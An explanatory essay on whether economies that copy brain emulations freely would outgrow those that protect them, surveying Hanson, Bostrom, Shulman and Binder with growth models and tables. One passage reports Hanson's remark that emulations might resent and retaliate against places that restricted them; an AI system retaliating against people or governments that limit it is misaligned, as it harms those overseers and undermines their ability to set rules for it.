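# Would economies that copy emulated minds without restriction outgrow those that protect them?

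## What is the argument that lax emulation economies would win?

A brain emulation, also called an upload or em, is a computer model of a particular human brain that behaves as that brain would. Nobody has built one, but economists and philosophers have written about emulations for more than thirty years because anyone with spare hardware could copy one like a file, skills and memories included, which has never been possible with any worker.

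Some of these writers infer that emulations would create a new kind of competition between countries. They argue that a jurisdiction that let firms copy, work and delete emulations as they pleased would grow very fast, and would in time outgrow, buy out or overpower any neighbour that guaranteed its emulations pay, rest or continued existence. No emulation economy exists yet, so their argument rests on economic models, comparisons with past societies and, in places, conjecture.

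### What an emulation is

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) describes how a brain could be emulated. Suppose scientists learn to model the small units of a brain (synapses, cells or clusters of cells) well enough to predict how each unit's state changes as its neighbours act on it. They then take a real brain apart, record each unit's state and connections, and run all the unit models together on a computer. If the unit models are good enough, the combined model responds to inputs with the same sort of outputs as the original brain. Hanson compares this to porting software, where a programmer can move a program to a new machine without understanding what it does, if she understands the language it is written in.

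To build other kinds of artificial intelligence, engineers must either understand intelligence well enough to write it from scratch or find a training procedure that produces it from data. An emulation requires neither, but it reproduces a whole person. An emulated contract lawyer knows contract law, but also gets tired, wants holidays and has views about dying. In his book *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) assumes that brains would remain too poorly understood for anyone to rearrange an emulation usefully, beyond a limited set of tweaks. On that assumption, an employer who wanted more work from an emulation would have to run it faster or make more copies.

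Hanson leaves open whether an emulation would feel anything. He notes only that it would have to act as if it had feelings, since the original did, and that many people would therefore believe it had them. Nobody would write welfare rules for emulations without at least suspecting that those people are right.

The technology is a long way off. The best-known results so far are wiring diagrams of tissue much smaller than a human brain. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published one for the brain of an adult fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons, and in 2025 the MICrONS consortium published one for a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, along with recordings of activity in many of its neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and a wiring diagram alone lacks much of what an emulation needs, namely each unit's internal state and the rule by which that state changes. Hanson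 guessed in 2016 that emulations would arrive within a century or so, and that other AI would be less than halfway to human level by then. The second guess looks doubtful now, since trained AI systems have advanced much faster than brain scanning. The argument about jurisdictions could hold even if the dates are wrong, but only if the labour of human-like minds is worth buying when the first emulations run.

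### Why copying matters

In Hanson's example, the contract lawyer has been emulated and is neutral about whether the world should contain more people like her when somebody offers to pay for a copy. She agrees if she thinks the copy would earn enough for a life worth living. She may agree even if the copy starts out in debt for its own hardware, provided that wages are high enough to cover the loan payments. The copy needs no childhood or law school. As long as the going wage exceeds her minimum, another copy is worth making, so the wage for contract lawyers falls towards the lowest figure that any one capable lawyer will accept. This can happen even if only a few people are willing to be copied, and much of the profession ends up as copies of one woman.

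That process stops at the subsistence wage, which just covers the hardware, energy and upkeep an emulation needs to keep running. Hanson expects almost all wages to fall within roughly a factor of four of that cost once emulations of about a thousand different people compete for jobs and a similar number of useful mental tweaks exist. His reasoning follows Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that wages sink to subsistence whenever population can grow faster than output. According to Econlib, an economics website, Malthus's model has failed for biological humans for centuries and works well only when minds can be copied like software.

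Growth, unlike low wages, might make a country powerful. Hanson's article *Brain emulation economies* (2015) suggests that an emulation economy might double in a month or less, because factories could make workers as fast as they make the machines those workers run. The world economy has lately taken about fifteen years to double.

### What each kind of economy would permit

A lax economy lets emulations be copied, worked and deleted without welfare rules. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) of *The Age of Em* describes two ways an employer might use that freedom. A hospital wants a surgeon around the clock, but an emulated brain still needs sleep. The hospital could give the surgeon one good night's rest, save a copy, run it until it tires, then delete it and start again from the rested version. Alternatively, a firm could keep one emulation permanently on holiday, make a thousand copies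 of it each morning, work them for twenty-four hours and delete them. Every copy would remember a life of leisure, while 99.9 per cent of the workforce would be at work at any moment.

Uglier practices would also be legal. Hanson mentions that someone could try to reshape an emulation's values with the equivalent of drugs or torture, restarting it from the same saved state after every failed attempt. He does not recommend this, and he suspects ordinary human variety would make it unnecessary, but he thinks someone would do it if it worked.

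A protective economy limits copying, or guarantees emulations pay, rest, consent or continued existence. Its laws might let every emulation veto its own copying, set a minimum wage above the cost of hardware, require time off, and forbid employers to end a copy that wants to go on. Keeping unwanted copies running could be cheaper than it sounds because, as Hanson points out, the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, so a retired one could live on very slowly for very little.

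A state that guaranteed every upload a minimum income would also have to limit copying. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that such a state would go bankrupt very quickly if it allowed unlimited copying, however fast its economy grew. The number of copies could double within days, and each new copy would be entitled to the income.

Real jurisdictions would fall between the two types, as Hanson's own scenario does. In *The Age of Em*, many emulations can refuse to be copied and most have a right to end their lives. Slavery is possible there, but slave owners gain little from it because wages are so close to subsistence that there is almost nothing to take.

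### Where the argument comes from

Hanson's 1994 essay contains most of the argument. He expects voters who already dislike foreign competition for their jobs to dislike "machine-people" much more, and he discusses how governments might respond.

They might ban uploading or copying. He answers that without a world government or strong agreements between states, some country would develop uploads anyway, so a ban would only delay them. Even a world government might miss copying hidden by good cryptography. He also argues that computers would keep improving while politicians held back scanning, so the first emulations would be cheaper to copy and run faster, and latecomers would have less chance of competing with them. The change would also be more sudden, which would raise the risk of war.

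He thinks taxes are better than bans. A government could tax uploads and their copies and pay the proceeds to whoever would otherwise lose. Total wealth would then grow more slowly than with no tax, but still faster than with no uploads. He likes segregation least, because violence is more common between groups that live apart than between groups that mix. Exiling uploads to space or the sea, or treating them as property, would therefore invite the revolt that people fear. He also considers especially heavy upload taxes unwise, which leaves a fairly narrow range of acceptable tax rates.

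These policies mostly protect humans from emulations. The tax would mainly compensate ordinary people whose wages have collapsed, and no measure on the list shields an emulation from its employer. Hanson also argues for integration, which would benefit emulations, but he does so for the sake of peace. He does not predict conquest in the essay, and he sees no clear military consequences beyond the general risks of rapid change. Copying makes soldiers cheaper, as it makes all labour cheaper, but we can infer little from this about whether attack costs more than defence, or about how quickly states can arm.

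Ten years later, Bostrom states the claim about rival powers outright in his paper. He fears that competition among uploads would favour minds that do nothing except work, or even minds that are no longer conscious. He calls agents that keep both consciousness and a taste for play, love or art "eudaemonic". A government could help them by banning their ruthless competitors, but a ban would lose a lot of productive work, so he prefers to tax the competitors and subsidise the eudaemonic agents.

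Bostrom then asks who could sustain such a policy. A single country could change which minds flourish inside its borders, but countries also compete, so selection would act among them too. Powers that maximised output would outperform those that spent some of their output on eudaemonic life, and the less competitive powers would become marginal, die out or repeal their policies. With uploads multiplying as fast as they could, this might not take long. Governments that foresaw defeat might even cut back their protections before any rival reached them. Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton" could sustain the policy. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, which might be a world government or something as loose as a stable alliance.

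Bostrom supports this step with an analogy from selection among organisms to selection among states, not with a growth model. He acknowledges that he sees no strong reason for or against the view that such competition is the default course of events. He also doubts that the less efficient side must always die out, since agents who can bargain may join the winning coalition and hold it to its promises. His eudaemonic policies only partly match emulation welfare as defined above. Both include a guaranteed day off, but a veto over one's own copying is a matter of consent, which his argument does not depend on.

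Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) considers worlds in which no single agent is in charge. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 17* summarises the opening part of its eleventh chapter. Given cheap substitutes for human workers, little regulation and secure property, human wages fall to about the price of the substitute, and the owners of capital take all the income. If new minds draw on a common pool of resources when they are created, their numbers rise until resources run short, but this is avoidable if their makers must provide for them from their own resources. This analysis covers a single lightly regulated world, not competition between strict and loose jurisdictions.

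The argument also has to be pieced together from *The Age of Em*. Hanson usually assumes competitive markets and low regulation, either because they seem most likely or because they are simple enough to analyse. The book therefore derives near-subsistence wages from weak regulation, but it does not prove that regulation must be weak. Hanson allows that strong global coordination could prevent such wages by regulating copying, but he thinks this would take a degree of surveillance that is hard to manage. Together with the 1994 remark about bans, this implies that local rules fail because some other place has none. *Brain emulation economies* adds that emulations can meet in virtual reality without congesting roads, so most of them might gather in a few enormous cities, perhaps only one, and only a few huge nations would matter.

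Hanson's bluntest statement of this argument is a Reddit answer, which Afflictor's *A Few Places Will Let Ems Go Wild* reprints. He wrote that most places will probably move slowly, with commissions, reports and small trials. A few will leave emulations unrestricted, perhaps out of neglect, and will quickly grow to dominate the world economy. There may be conflict, but "eventually places allowing ems will win". He added that emulations might resent the places that had held them back, and even retaliate.

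The losers in Hanson's answer are places that keep emulations out or restrict them to trials. A protective economy lets them in, employs them and allows copying under rules. An economy with an emulation workforce could double as often as every month, while one without might double every fifteen years. The effect of welfare rules on growth is a separate question. It might be large or trivial, and Hanson's answer doesn't show which. Of these texts, only Bostrom's compares powers that protect emulations with powers that don't, and it gives no numbers.

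### The four premises

Put together, the argument needs four things to be true.

1. **Protection slows growth.** An economy that limits copying, or guarantees pay, rest, consent or continued existence, expands more slowly than one that does none of this. The growth rate of the lax economy minus that of the protective one is the growth gap.
2. **The gap lasts.** It stays open long enough for the lax economy to overtake a protective one that began larger, and then to pull far ahead.
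3. **Greater size can be turned into control.** The larger economy can buy the smaller one's land, firms and hardware, or defeat it in war, or put it under enough pressure that it gives up its rules.
4. **Nothing blocks that conversion.** No world government, binding agreement, law of property or cheap defence stops the larger economy from using its advantage.

The sections below test each of these premises in turn, since they call for different kinds of evidence. Whether rest days reduce output is an economic question that models and the record of past labour systems can partly answer. Whether a rich state can subdue a poorer, well-entrenched one depends on weapons and terrain. The last premise is largely about politics, and Guive Assadi has set out three conditions on which it depends. He uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future that competition produces and almost no one would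 have chosen.

The number of premises the argument needs depends on what winning means. Bostrom distinguishes two ways one kind of agent can be outcompeted. It may lose what it has and disappear, or it may keep its wealth and numbers while its share of the world's wealth shrinks towards nothing. If the same distinction is applied to jurisdictions, the first two premises are enough to imply that a protective economy's share would shrink. This could happen even if its borders were secure and its emulations were all still paid and rested. Bostrom would count even that as a disaster, because resources that might have supported better lives would have gone to the fast growers. For the protective economy to lose its territory, property or laws to a rival, the other two premises must also hold. But a government could repeal its protections in advance just because it believed the argument, even if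 those two premises were false.

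## Why would free copying of workers make an economy grow faster?

Suppose a workshop has ten lathes and ten machinists. An eleventh lathe would help a little, because a machinist could move to it when hers broke down, but a twentieth would stand idle unless the owner also hired more machinists. Economists use the term diminishing returns for this pattern, in which one input grows, the others stay the same, and each extra unit adds less output than the one before.

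Whole economies have the same problem, because factories can turn out machines in weeks while a skilled worker takes about twenty years to raise and train. In a common textbook model, where capital owners receive a third of output and workers the rest, doubling the machines alone raises output by 26 per cent, while doubling both machines and workers doubles it. Rich countries therefore build fewer machines than they could. Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, points out in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and that most investment only replaces worn-out equipment, since nobody would be free to staff extra factories. He writes about AI and robots, but his point holds for any worker that a factory can make.

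Farming economies depended on land in much the same way. The essay *Explosive growth from substitution* describes a 2025 paper by the economists Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, who attribute much of Britain's growth in the Industrial Revolution to a shift to production that relied less on land. If they are right, growth has jumped before when an input that people could not multiply became less important.

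Copying would do the same for labour. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) gives the simplest version, Y = AK + BL, where Y is output, K is the stock of machines, L is the number of human workers and B is the output of each worker. The machines can do everything the workers do, so A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If A is 0.5 and people put all output into more machines, the stock grows by 50 per cent a year, even without new inventions and however slowly the human population grows. An emulation and its hardware would be a machine of this kind.

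### Copies on credit

The contract lawyer in Hanson's 1994 essay agrees to be copied whenever the copy would earn more than her minimum. As an invented example of how fast such copies could multiply, suppose each one costs 6,000 to make, earns 14,000 a year and costs 2,000 a year to run, leaving a surplus of 12,000 a year. If the whole surplus goes into more copies, their number grows at a rate of 12,000/6,000 = 2, or 200% a year. With continuous compounding, it doubles every (ln 2)/2 years, or about 4.2 months.

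A copy working alone would need six months to save the price of another. A thousand copies who pooled their savings could buy a new one every four and a half hours, and each new copy would start earning at once, so the group would double in less than six months. After a year it would be about seven times as large.

Loans remove the need to save before the first purchase, and each copy repays its loan out of its wages. Hanson suggests that lenders could protect themselves by refusing anyone whose fellow copies had deliberately defaulted, or by lending to a whole family of copies at once. A copy can also borrow to learn a new trade if wages there exceed an emulation's minimum by enough to cover the cost of training. Hanson expects the population to grow as fast as people can arrange loans, build brains and bodies, and learn new jobs, and as fast as firms can find work for the newcomers.

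Copies of one lawyer might agree to stay scarce, which would keep their fees up. Hanson thinks some families of copies would do this to recover the cost of training. Such an agreement fails once enough other people with the same skill are willing to be copied for less. Wages then fall to the lowest level workers will accept, and that level can fall too, because lenders look for able people who will work for little. Hanson thinks wages would stop falling only when a further cut would make workers so much less productive that they couldn't afford even the lower standard of living.

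Falling wages slow the copying down:

| Yearly wage | Surplus after running costs | Growth rate of copies | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14,000 | 12,000 | 2 a year | 4.2 months |
| 8,000 | 6,000 | 1 a year | 8.3 months |
| 5,000 | 3,000 | 0.5 a year | 17 months |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0 | never |

How soon wages fall depends on what else is growing. If the supply of factories, energy and land stays fixed and labour's share of output is two-thirds, each doubling of the number of copies cuts the wage by about a fifth. After three years there are about 20 times as many copies as at the start, compared with about 400 times as many if the wage had stayed constant. Growth stops at 343 times the original number, when the wage has fallen to 2,000 and nobody has anything left to invest.

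Energy, factories and usable land have to expand along with the copies. Trammell and Korinek compare the arrival of humanoid robots to immigration. If the newcomers have the same mix of skills as everyone else, wages return to their old level once people have built enough equipment for the larger population.

Investors would fund copies before that equipment, though, because at a wage of 14,000 a copy returns 200 per cent a year on its purchase price, and hardly any factory could match that. As they added copies, wages would fall until the two investments were equally profitable. If factories could return 50 per cent, the wage would settle at 5,000, of which 2,000 covers running costs and 3,000 pays the lender a 50 per cent return on the hardware. The copy keeps nothing, so it is on a subsistence wage, but the economy still doubles every 17 months as long as lenders reinvest their 3,000.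 However quickly computers can copy files, the long-run growth rate depends on how quickly factories and power stations can produce more of themselves.

The example also assumes that people reinvest everything. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, argued that human impatience normally limits investment, and that only a technology with very high returns could push the economy into a fast mode, where investment is limited by the world's total wealth instead. Copies that paid back their cost in six months would probably have high enough returns.

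### Hanson's growth model

Hanson built a formal model of this in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001). Its production function is

Y = A·Lᵅ·Kᵝ·Mᵞ

where Y is output, A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, from buildings to education. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. Hanson sets α at 0.25, so one per cent more labour gives about a quarter of one per cent more output. He sets β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02.

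Total labour is L = H + U, where H is human work and U is the work of machines intelligent enough to replace humans, such as uploads. While those machines cost too much, nobody buys any and U is zero. Once computers are cheap enough that a machine worker earns investors as much as an ordinary computer does, investors buy as many machine workers as the economy can use.

Some of Hanson's assumptions make growth faster, such as that equipment never wears out and that people can build any amount of it instantly. Others make it slower. General technology improves at a steady 1 per cent a year, however much the economy speeds up, and the three exponents add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by only about 70 per cent. Hanson chose exponents this low to rule out growth that keeps accelerating and to keep his estimates conservative. He also holds interest rates constant, lets the human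 population grow by 1.5 per cent a year, and assumes that computer prices halve every two years.

Write a for the growth of technology, h for the growth of the human population and p for the rate at which computers get cheaper, about 0.35 a year. Without machine workers, steady growth is

(a + αh + γp) / (1 − β − γ)

which comes to 4.3 per cent a year, a doubling time of 16 years. With machine workers it is

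(a + (α + γ)p) / (1 − α − β − γ)

which comes to 45 per cent a year, a doubling time of about 18 months.

Most of this jump comes from cheaper hardware. Before the change, falling computer prices act on an input with an exponent of 0.02, but afterwards they act on labour too, and the exponent rises to 0.27. If computer prices stayed flat, the same formulas would give 2.9 per cent growth without machine workers and 4.3 per cent with them, so copying alone would raise the growth rate by only about half. The tenfold figure therefore depends on hardware for these workers halving in price every two years, and a country could buy that hardware whatever its welfare rules.

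Hanson tries several variations. If people insist on humans for some jobs, so that human labour keeps an exponent of 0.05, the economy doubles every 27 months. If he raises all three exponents by a fifth, and slows technical progress to keep the earlier growth rate unchanged, the doubling time drops below six months, because less of production then depends on inputs that people can't multiply. In another variation, technology improves with experience, and a little automation is then enough to make growth keep accelerating instead of staying steady.

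In another version, machines take over jobs one type at a time, and humans keep the jobs where their advantage is largest. Suppose we rank job types by that advantage, and it is three times as large three-quarters of the way up the ranking as a quarter of the way up. If output per person grows by 22 per cent a year, machines would take only four years to go from doing a quarter of job types to doing three-quarters.

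### Doubling every month

Hanson's later estimates are much shorter, and he reaches them in other ways. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), he extrapolates from history. He estimates that the human population doubled about every quarter of a million years while people hunted and gathered. Farming populations doubled about every 900 years, roughly 250 times as fast, and the industrial economy doubles about every 15 years, 60 times as fast again. If the next jump is similar, he writes, the economy will double in a week to a month.

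Hanson's own factors give a longer range, from about three weeks (15 years divided by 250) to three months (15 years divided by 60). The extrapolation also rests on only two jumps, and the older one relies on rough guesses about prehistoric populations. A reviewer in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* found it "a bit hard to swallow" that the next jump would match the earlier ones. Hanson accepts that it would be foolish to confidently expect the pattern to continue, but he thinks it would also be foolish to ignore it.

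The same article gives economic reasons for a jump in growth. Hanson thinks that making and retiring workers as needed could by itself double or quadruple growth rates, cutting the doubling time from 15 years to between four and eight, which is still much longer than a month. The rest of the speed-up would come from cheaper computers, and from faster innovation as more people use and study them.

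In a blog post, *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, Hanson uses a different argument to reach a doubling time of a month. He writes that factories can usually double physical capital in a few weeks to a few months, and that only the shortage of workers stops the whole economy from growing at that speed. In the post, he doesn't explain where the figure for factories comes from. A car plant may well produce cars worth as much as the plant itself within months, but it buys steel, parts and electricity, and the suppliers of these would also have to double.

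### How fast could machines build more machines?

In a series of posts called *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder estimates how long the whole supply chain would take to double. He starts from US government tables of what each of about 400 industries buys from the others, and adds data on how much equipment each industry needs and how fast that equipment wears out. He then computes the fastest the economy could grow if machines did all the work and people reinvested all output. He assumes no new technology beyond what replaces the workers. Such an economy would make far more machinery, metal and buildings than today's, and far fewer consumer goods.

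These are his figures for plants that run around the clock except for normal maintenance. Each row includes the costs in the rows above it.

| What the calculation includes | Growth rate a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Doubled mining and fuel costs | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 0.59 | 14 months |
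| Household consumption | 0.32 | 26 months |

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar reach a similar answer in *The industrial explosion* (2025), a research note they call rough. They tentatively estimate that, with present physical technology and plentiful AI labour, robots able to build more robots could double in number in about a year. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, a number that was doubling every six months from a tiny base. They also made about 570,000 robotic arms, a number that was doubling only every eight years.

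All three estimates concern robots, most of them controlled by AI. Emulations might cost much more to run, because they have to model the brain's individual units, which could take far more computing than matching what the brain does. Binder assumes that about a thousand trillion operations a second can match a human brain's performance, and he notes that plausible estimates span four orders of magnitude. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much as in his central case, the 11 months in the second row become 18. In a reply to readers of the series, he accepts that computing costs a thousand times higher could slow growth a lot, though he expects those costs to fall.

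### Construction, energy and materials

Construction time would slow growth, because most factories take one to two years to build and their materials produce nothing until they are finished. Binder calculates that if every structure delayed the use of its materials by two years, growth would drop from 0.79 to 0.49 a year, and the economy would double in 17 months instead of 11. He thinks the actual delay would be shorter, because builders commit materials gradually, so materials wait on average for only about half the construction time. Tesla's Shanghai factory took 168 days to build, and Binder thinks robot crews working around the clock might finish most buildings in three to six months.

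Growth would also be slower in the early years than the table suggests, because today's economy has the wrong mix of industries for growing quickly. It has few robots and too few of the machine tools that make them. Binder expects total output to take several years to double for the first time. Electricity generation would double in about four years, and again in another two.

Energy may limit growth more than metal does. Mining is only about 1 per cent of output, so more expensive ore has little effect on growth. Copper is the worst case, but aluminium could replace it in most electrical equipment. In an economy ten times the present size, miners would be close to the point where the remaining copper is in ordinary rock and takes at least a hundred times as much energy to extract. Oil is harder to replace on this scale, and Binder finds that building a fourfold larger economy by present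 methods would largely exhaust oil reserves. With nuclear power in place of fossil fuels, growth falls from 0.79 to 0.50 a year, and with solar panels and batteries it falls to 0.45.

The solar figure is probably too high because it includes only four hours of battery storage. A reader pointed out that this is far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed. A commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's note raises a more basic problem: every solar panel must first generate as much energy as went into making it. If that takes a year, an economy running entirely on panels would need at least about eight months to double its energy supply, even if it used all its energy to make panels. Better panels would shorten this. Still, the limit is a strong objection to the idea that an economy could double every month, and a much weaker one to doubling every year or two.

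Readers also asked about chips, since factories for the most advanced ones are complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital his economy needs, though he said he hadn't looked into it in detail. Data centres account for only about 0.5 per cent of output in his fastest-growing economy. A chip shortage would matter more in an economy of emulations, because every emulated worker runs on chips and the shortage would directly limit the workforce.

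Some of these limits might ease if people redesigned production. Binder notes later in his series that today's methods save labour because labour is expensive, and use long-lasting equipment because interest rates are low. With nearly free workers and very high returns, other methods would be more profitable and growth could be faster. But none of his figures comes near a doubling every month, so a doubling time of one to two years seems the better supported guess for an emulation economy without much new technology.

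### Work that resists automation

If machines can't do some essential task, that task could limit output in the rest of the economy. Binder answers that workers who lose other jobs can move to that task. If humans must still do one task in twenty, output can grow twentyfold before the economy needs more human workers, and by then somebody may have automated the task. This assumes that displaced workers can learn the remaining jobs, and some couldn't.

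Emulations largely avoid this problem. An emulated surgeon could do whatever the original could, given a good enough body. Hanson similarly argues in the IEEE Spectrum article that ordinary machines have taken over human tasks a few at a time, but emulations would be about as good as humans at nearly everything, so a small fall in their price could make them the cheaper choice for a vast range of jobs at once.

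### Economists' doubts

Some of the disagreement is about whether machines will replace workers at all. Binder complains that a Nobel laureate's widely cited forecast, that AI will add about 1 per cent to US output over ten years, treats AI as if it would stay near its 2023 level. This dispute doesn't affect arguments about emulations, which assume that emulations exist and can do human work.

The objection to the growth model is harder to dismiss. *The limits to explosive growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that forecasts of explosive growth rely on the "AK" model, where output rises in proportion to capital no matter how much capital there already is. If some input can't grow, diminishing returns come back. Trammell and Korinek accept this, but find that the effect depends greatly on the fixed input's share of output. They put the share of natural resources below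 5 per cent, and even with a land share of 5 per cent, full automation raises long-run growth more than tenfold. The exponents in Hanson's formulas, by contrast, leave 23 per cent for inputs that people can't accumulate, and copying without cheaper computers raises growth by only half. Nobody knows which figure would suit an emulation economy, because resources that are cheap today could become its scarcest input. The final limits on energy and matter would come later still.

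Readers of Binder's series asked who would buy all this output, since people want only so many cars. One answer was that governments could spend without limit on an arms race. Emulations would also be customers, because each needs hardware and energy for as long as it runs.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu weigh nine objections of this kind in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). They find most of them unlikely to be decisive and think explosive growth is plausible if AI can replace human labour broadly. But they don't think high confidence is justified, partly because physical bottlenecks and regulation could matter a lot. Someone who reposted Fin Moorhouse's 2026 interview with Binder on the Effective Altruism Forum similarly wrote that Binder's work shows such growth is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

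Binder expects regulation to slow things down but doubts it could stop them. He argues that if one US state banned the robots, firms would build in the next state, which would collect the profits. Like Hanson's argument about bans on emulations, this applies to places that refuse the new workers altogether. An economy that protected emulations would have its own copies, factories and cheap computers, so its growth would fall behind only as far as its rules reduced the number of copies, their working hours or the share of output that went into building more.

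## How much growth would welfare protection cost?

An emulation economy grows by spending its workers' earnings on more workers and on the buildings, power stations and tools they use. Most welfare rules take a share of that money, which slows growth but leaves it exponential. A cap on the number of copies hurts growth more, because adding buildings and tools without adding workers brings diminishing returns, and fast growth eventually stops.

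In the invented example above, a copy costs 6,000 to make and leaves a surplus of 12,000 a year. Suppose a protective economy makes employers spend 4,000 of that surplus on each copy's welfare. If people reinvest the rest, growth drops from 2 a year to 8,000/6,000 = 1.33, and the doubling time lengthens from 4.2 months to about 6.2. The growth gap is 0.67 a year. If both economies start at the same size, the lax one will be almost twice as large as the protective one after one year and more than seven times as large after three.

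More generally, the growth rate is

g = s(hw − c − p) / k

where w is what a copy's hardware earns in a year if it is always busy, h is the share of the time it works, c is the running cost, p is welfare spending, k is the price of a new copy, and s is the share of the surplus that people reinvest. Most protections change one of these quantities. The table applies them one at a time, on the assumption that the 14,000 in the example is what constantly busy hardware earns. An inspector costs as much as a worker and earns nothing.

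| Rule | Growth rate a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 2.00 | 4.2 months |
| One inspector for every 100 workers | 1.98 | 4.2 months |
| Consent procedure costing 300 per new copy | 1.90 | 4.4 months |
| One day off in seven | 1.67 | 5.0 months |
| Welfare spending of 4,000 a year | 1.33 | 6.2 months |
| One inspector for every worker | 0.83 | 10 months |
| Eight-hour day, with rest on the same hardware | 0.44 | 19 months |

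### A cap on copies

Suppose a protective economy lets the number of copies grow twentyfold and then forbids any more. At a growth rate of 2, it reaches the cap after 18 months. From then on investors can buy only machinery, and returns fall until growth depends almost entirely on better technology. If technology improves by 1 per cent a year, output in the textbook model above eventually grows by about 1.5 per cent a year and takes 46 years to double.

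A government could limit the pace of copying instead of the total number of copies. If it let the number rise by 20 per cent a year, the economy would eventually grow by slightly more than 20 per cent a year, however profitable further copies might be.

Firms could get round either limit by running their existing copies faster. The cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, so a firm could buy about as much labour this way as by spending the same money on more copies. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, expect this to hold until speeds approach the limits of the technology. To bring diminishing returns back soon, a government would therefore have to limit the computing power that emulations use as well as their number.

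The faster a firm runs its workers, the sooner they may lose their flexibility. In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson expects minds to do so after perhaps several centuries of experience. A worker running a thousand times faster than a human would get through three centuries in less than four months. The firm would then want to replace it with a younger saved version, and the law would have to specify whether the replacement counts towards the cap.

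A government needs to cap the number of copies mainly if it promises every copy an income, as in Bostrom's 2004 example. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) also want rules on reproduction to prevent the creation of minds whose lives would go badly. Instead of a cap, a government that promised an income could require whoever makes a copy to fund its minimum income. That would slow growth by making copies more expensive, but it would not bring back diminishing returns.

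### Pay

Growth depends on how much people consume, whoever receives the money. A copy that lends out its pay funds new copies just as an owner would. If the copies in the example saved half of their 4,000, growth would be 1.67 instead of 1.33. Owners in a lax economy consume too, and if they spent a third of the surplus on themselves, their economy would also grow at 1.33.

Hanson argued in 1994 that selection would reduce spending on "frills" over time, because lineages of uploads that bought them would end up with a shrinking share of the wealth. This could also happen within an economy that protects uploads, where thrifty copies would gradually own more of the capital. But human owners who don't copy themselves might keep living in luxury as long as their property was secure.

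A minimum wage has to apply to what the copy keeps after its loan payments. If the law fixed only the gross wage, would-be copies might compete for the jobs by offering their lenders better terms, and the lenders would collect the difference.

A fixed welfare payment also becomes harder to afford as wages fall. In the later stage of the example, wages in the lax economy fall to 5,000 and all investments return 50 per cent a year. Suppose the law then guarantees each copy 4,000 on top of its running costs. The wage w must cover 2,000 for running costs, 4,000 for the copy and a return r on hardware worth 6,000, so w = 6,000 + 6,000r. If labour receives two-thirds of output and the technology is the same, r × w² must equal its value in the lax economy, which is 0.5 × 5,000². This gives a wage of about 7,400 and a return of 23 per cent. The protective economy doubles every 36 months, compared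 with 17 months for the lax one.

A guarantee of 400 would lower the return only to 46 per cent, for a doubling time of 18 months. How much a pay rule slows growth therefore depends mostly on how large the guarantee is relative to the cost of running an emulation. If a government set the guarantee at 4,000 when wages were 14,000, the same rule might more than halve growth once wages had fallen.

### Rest and deletion

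Rest is expensive because a resting mind uses as much computing as a working one. A firm could run its workers a thousand times faster during their holidays and have them back at work within minutes, but it would still pay for the computing used in every hour they experienced.

Even an employer in an unrestricted economy would allow some rest. Slate Star Codex quotes Hanson's estimate that fatigue lowers mental performance by about 0.1 per cent a minute and that rest restores about 1 per cent a minute, so workers should spend roughly a tenth of the day on breaks. Instead of giving a tired copy a longer rest, though, the employer could save money by replacing it with a fresh one. Hanson told io9 that a copy that works for eight hours and then ends needs a third as much hardware per hour of work as one that also rests for sixteen. He expected most workers to be of the first kind. In an interview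 with MIT IDE, the university's research group on the digital economy, he said that they would last only a few hours before they ended or retired.

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, makes the strongest case that protection would greatly reduce growth. He uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Such a group could restart its workers as the hospital restarts its surgeon, but it would do so for every short task and use the saved state in which the worker performed best. Shulman thinks this might raise productivity "severalfold" on tasks that take less than about an hour. For longer work, the group could save a new state after the worker had learned what the job required, then split the rest into short tasks.

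He describes this gain as something like a one-time multiplier of output. But in an economy that builds its own workers, higher output per machine also speeds up growth, because each machine's earnings cover the cost of its successor sooner. If a ban on the practice halved what a copy's hardware earned, from 14,000 to 7,000, growth would drop from 2 to 0.83. At the later stage, when factories have to expand as well, it would drop from 0.5 to about 0.25.

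Shulman expects larger gains from experiments. A firm could teach thousands or millions of copies of one worker by different methods, keep the best performers to start the next round and delete the others. It could also alter the software to imitate drugs or brain surgery. He expects most alterations to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make them more productive, and these gains would add up from one generation to the next. A protective economy could adopt any discovery that worked on other people's brains, so its lasting disadvantage would come from methods that worked only on the person they were developed on.

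Hanson replied in his Overcoming Bias post *Shulman On Superorgs* that property, contracts and trade could cheaply provide most of these gains without extreme loyalty to a group. He also thought that constantly restarting one version of a worker could greatly reduce innovation. Copies that adapt to different jobs learn different things, and there may be no way to merge what they have learned into one mind. In comments on an Econlib review, he added that workers in many jobs learn useful things over time about customers, tools and suppliers. If he is right, deleting workers every few hours would be more useful in surgery and call centres than in management or research, and a ban would slow growth less.

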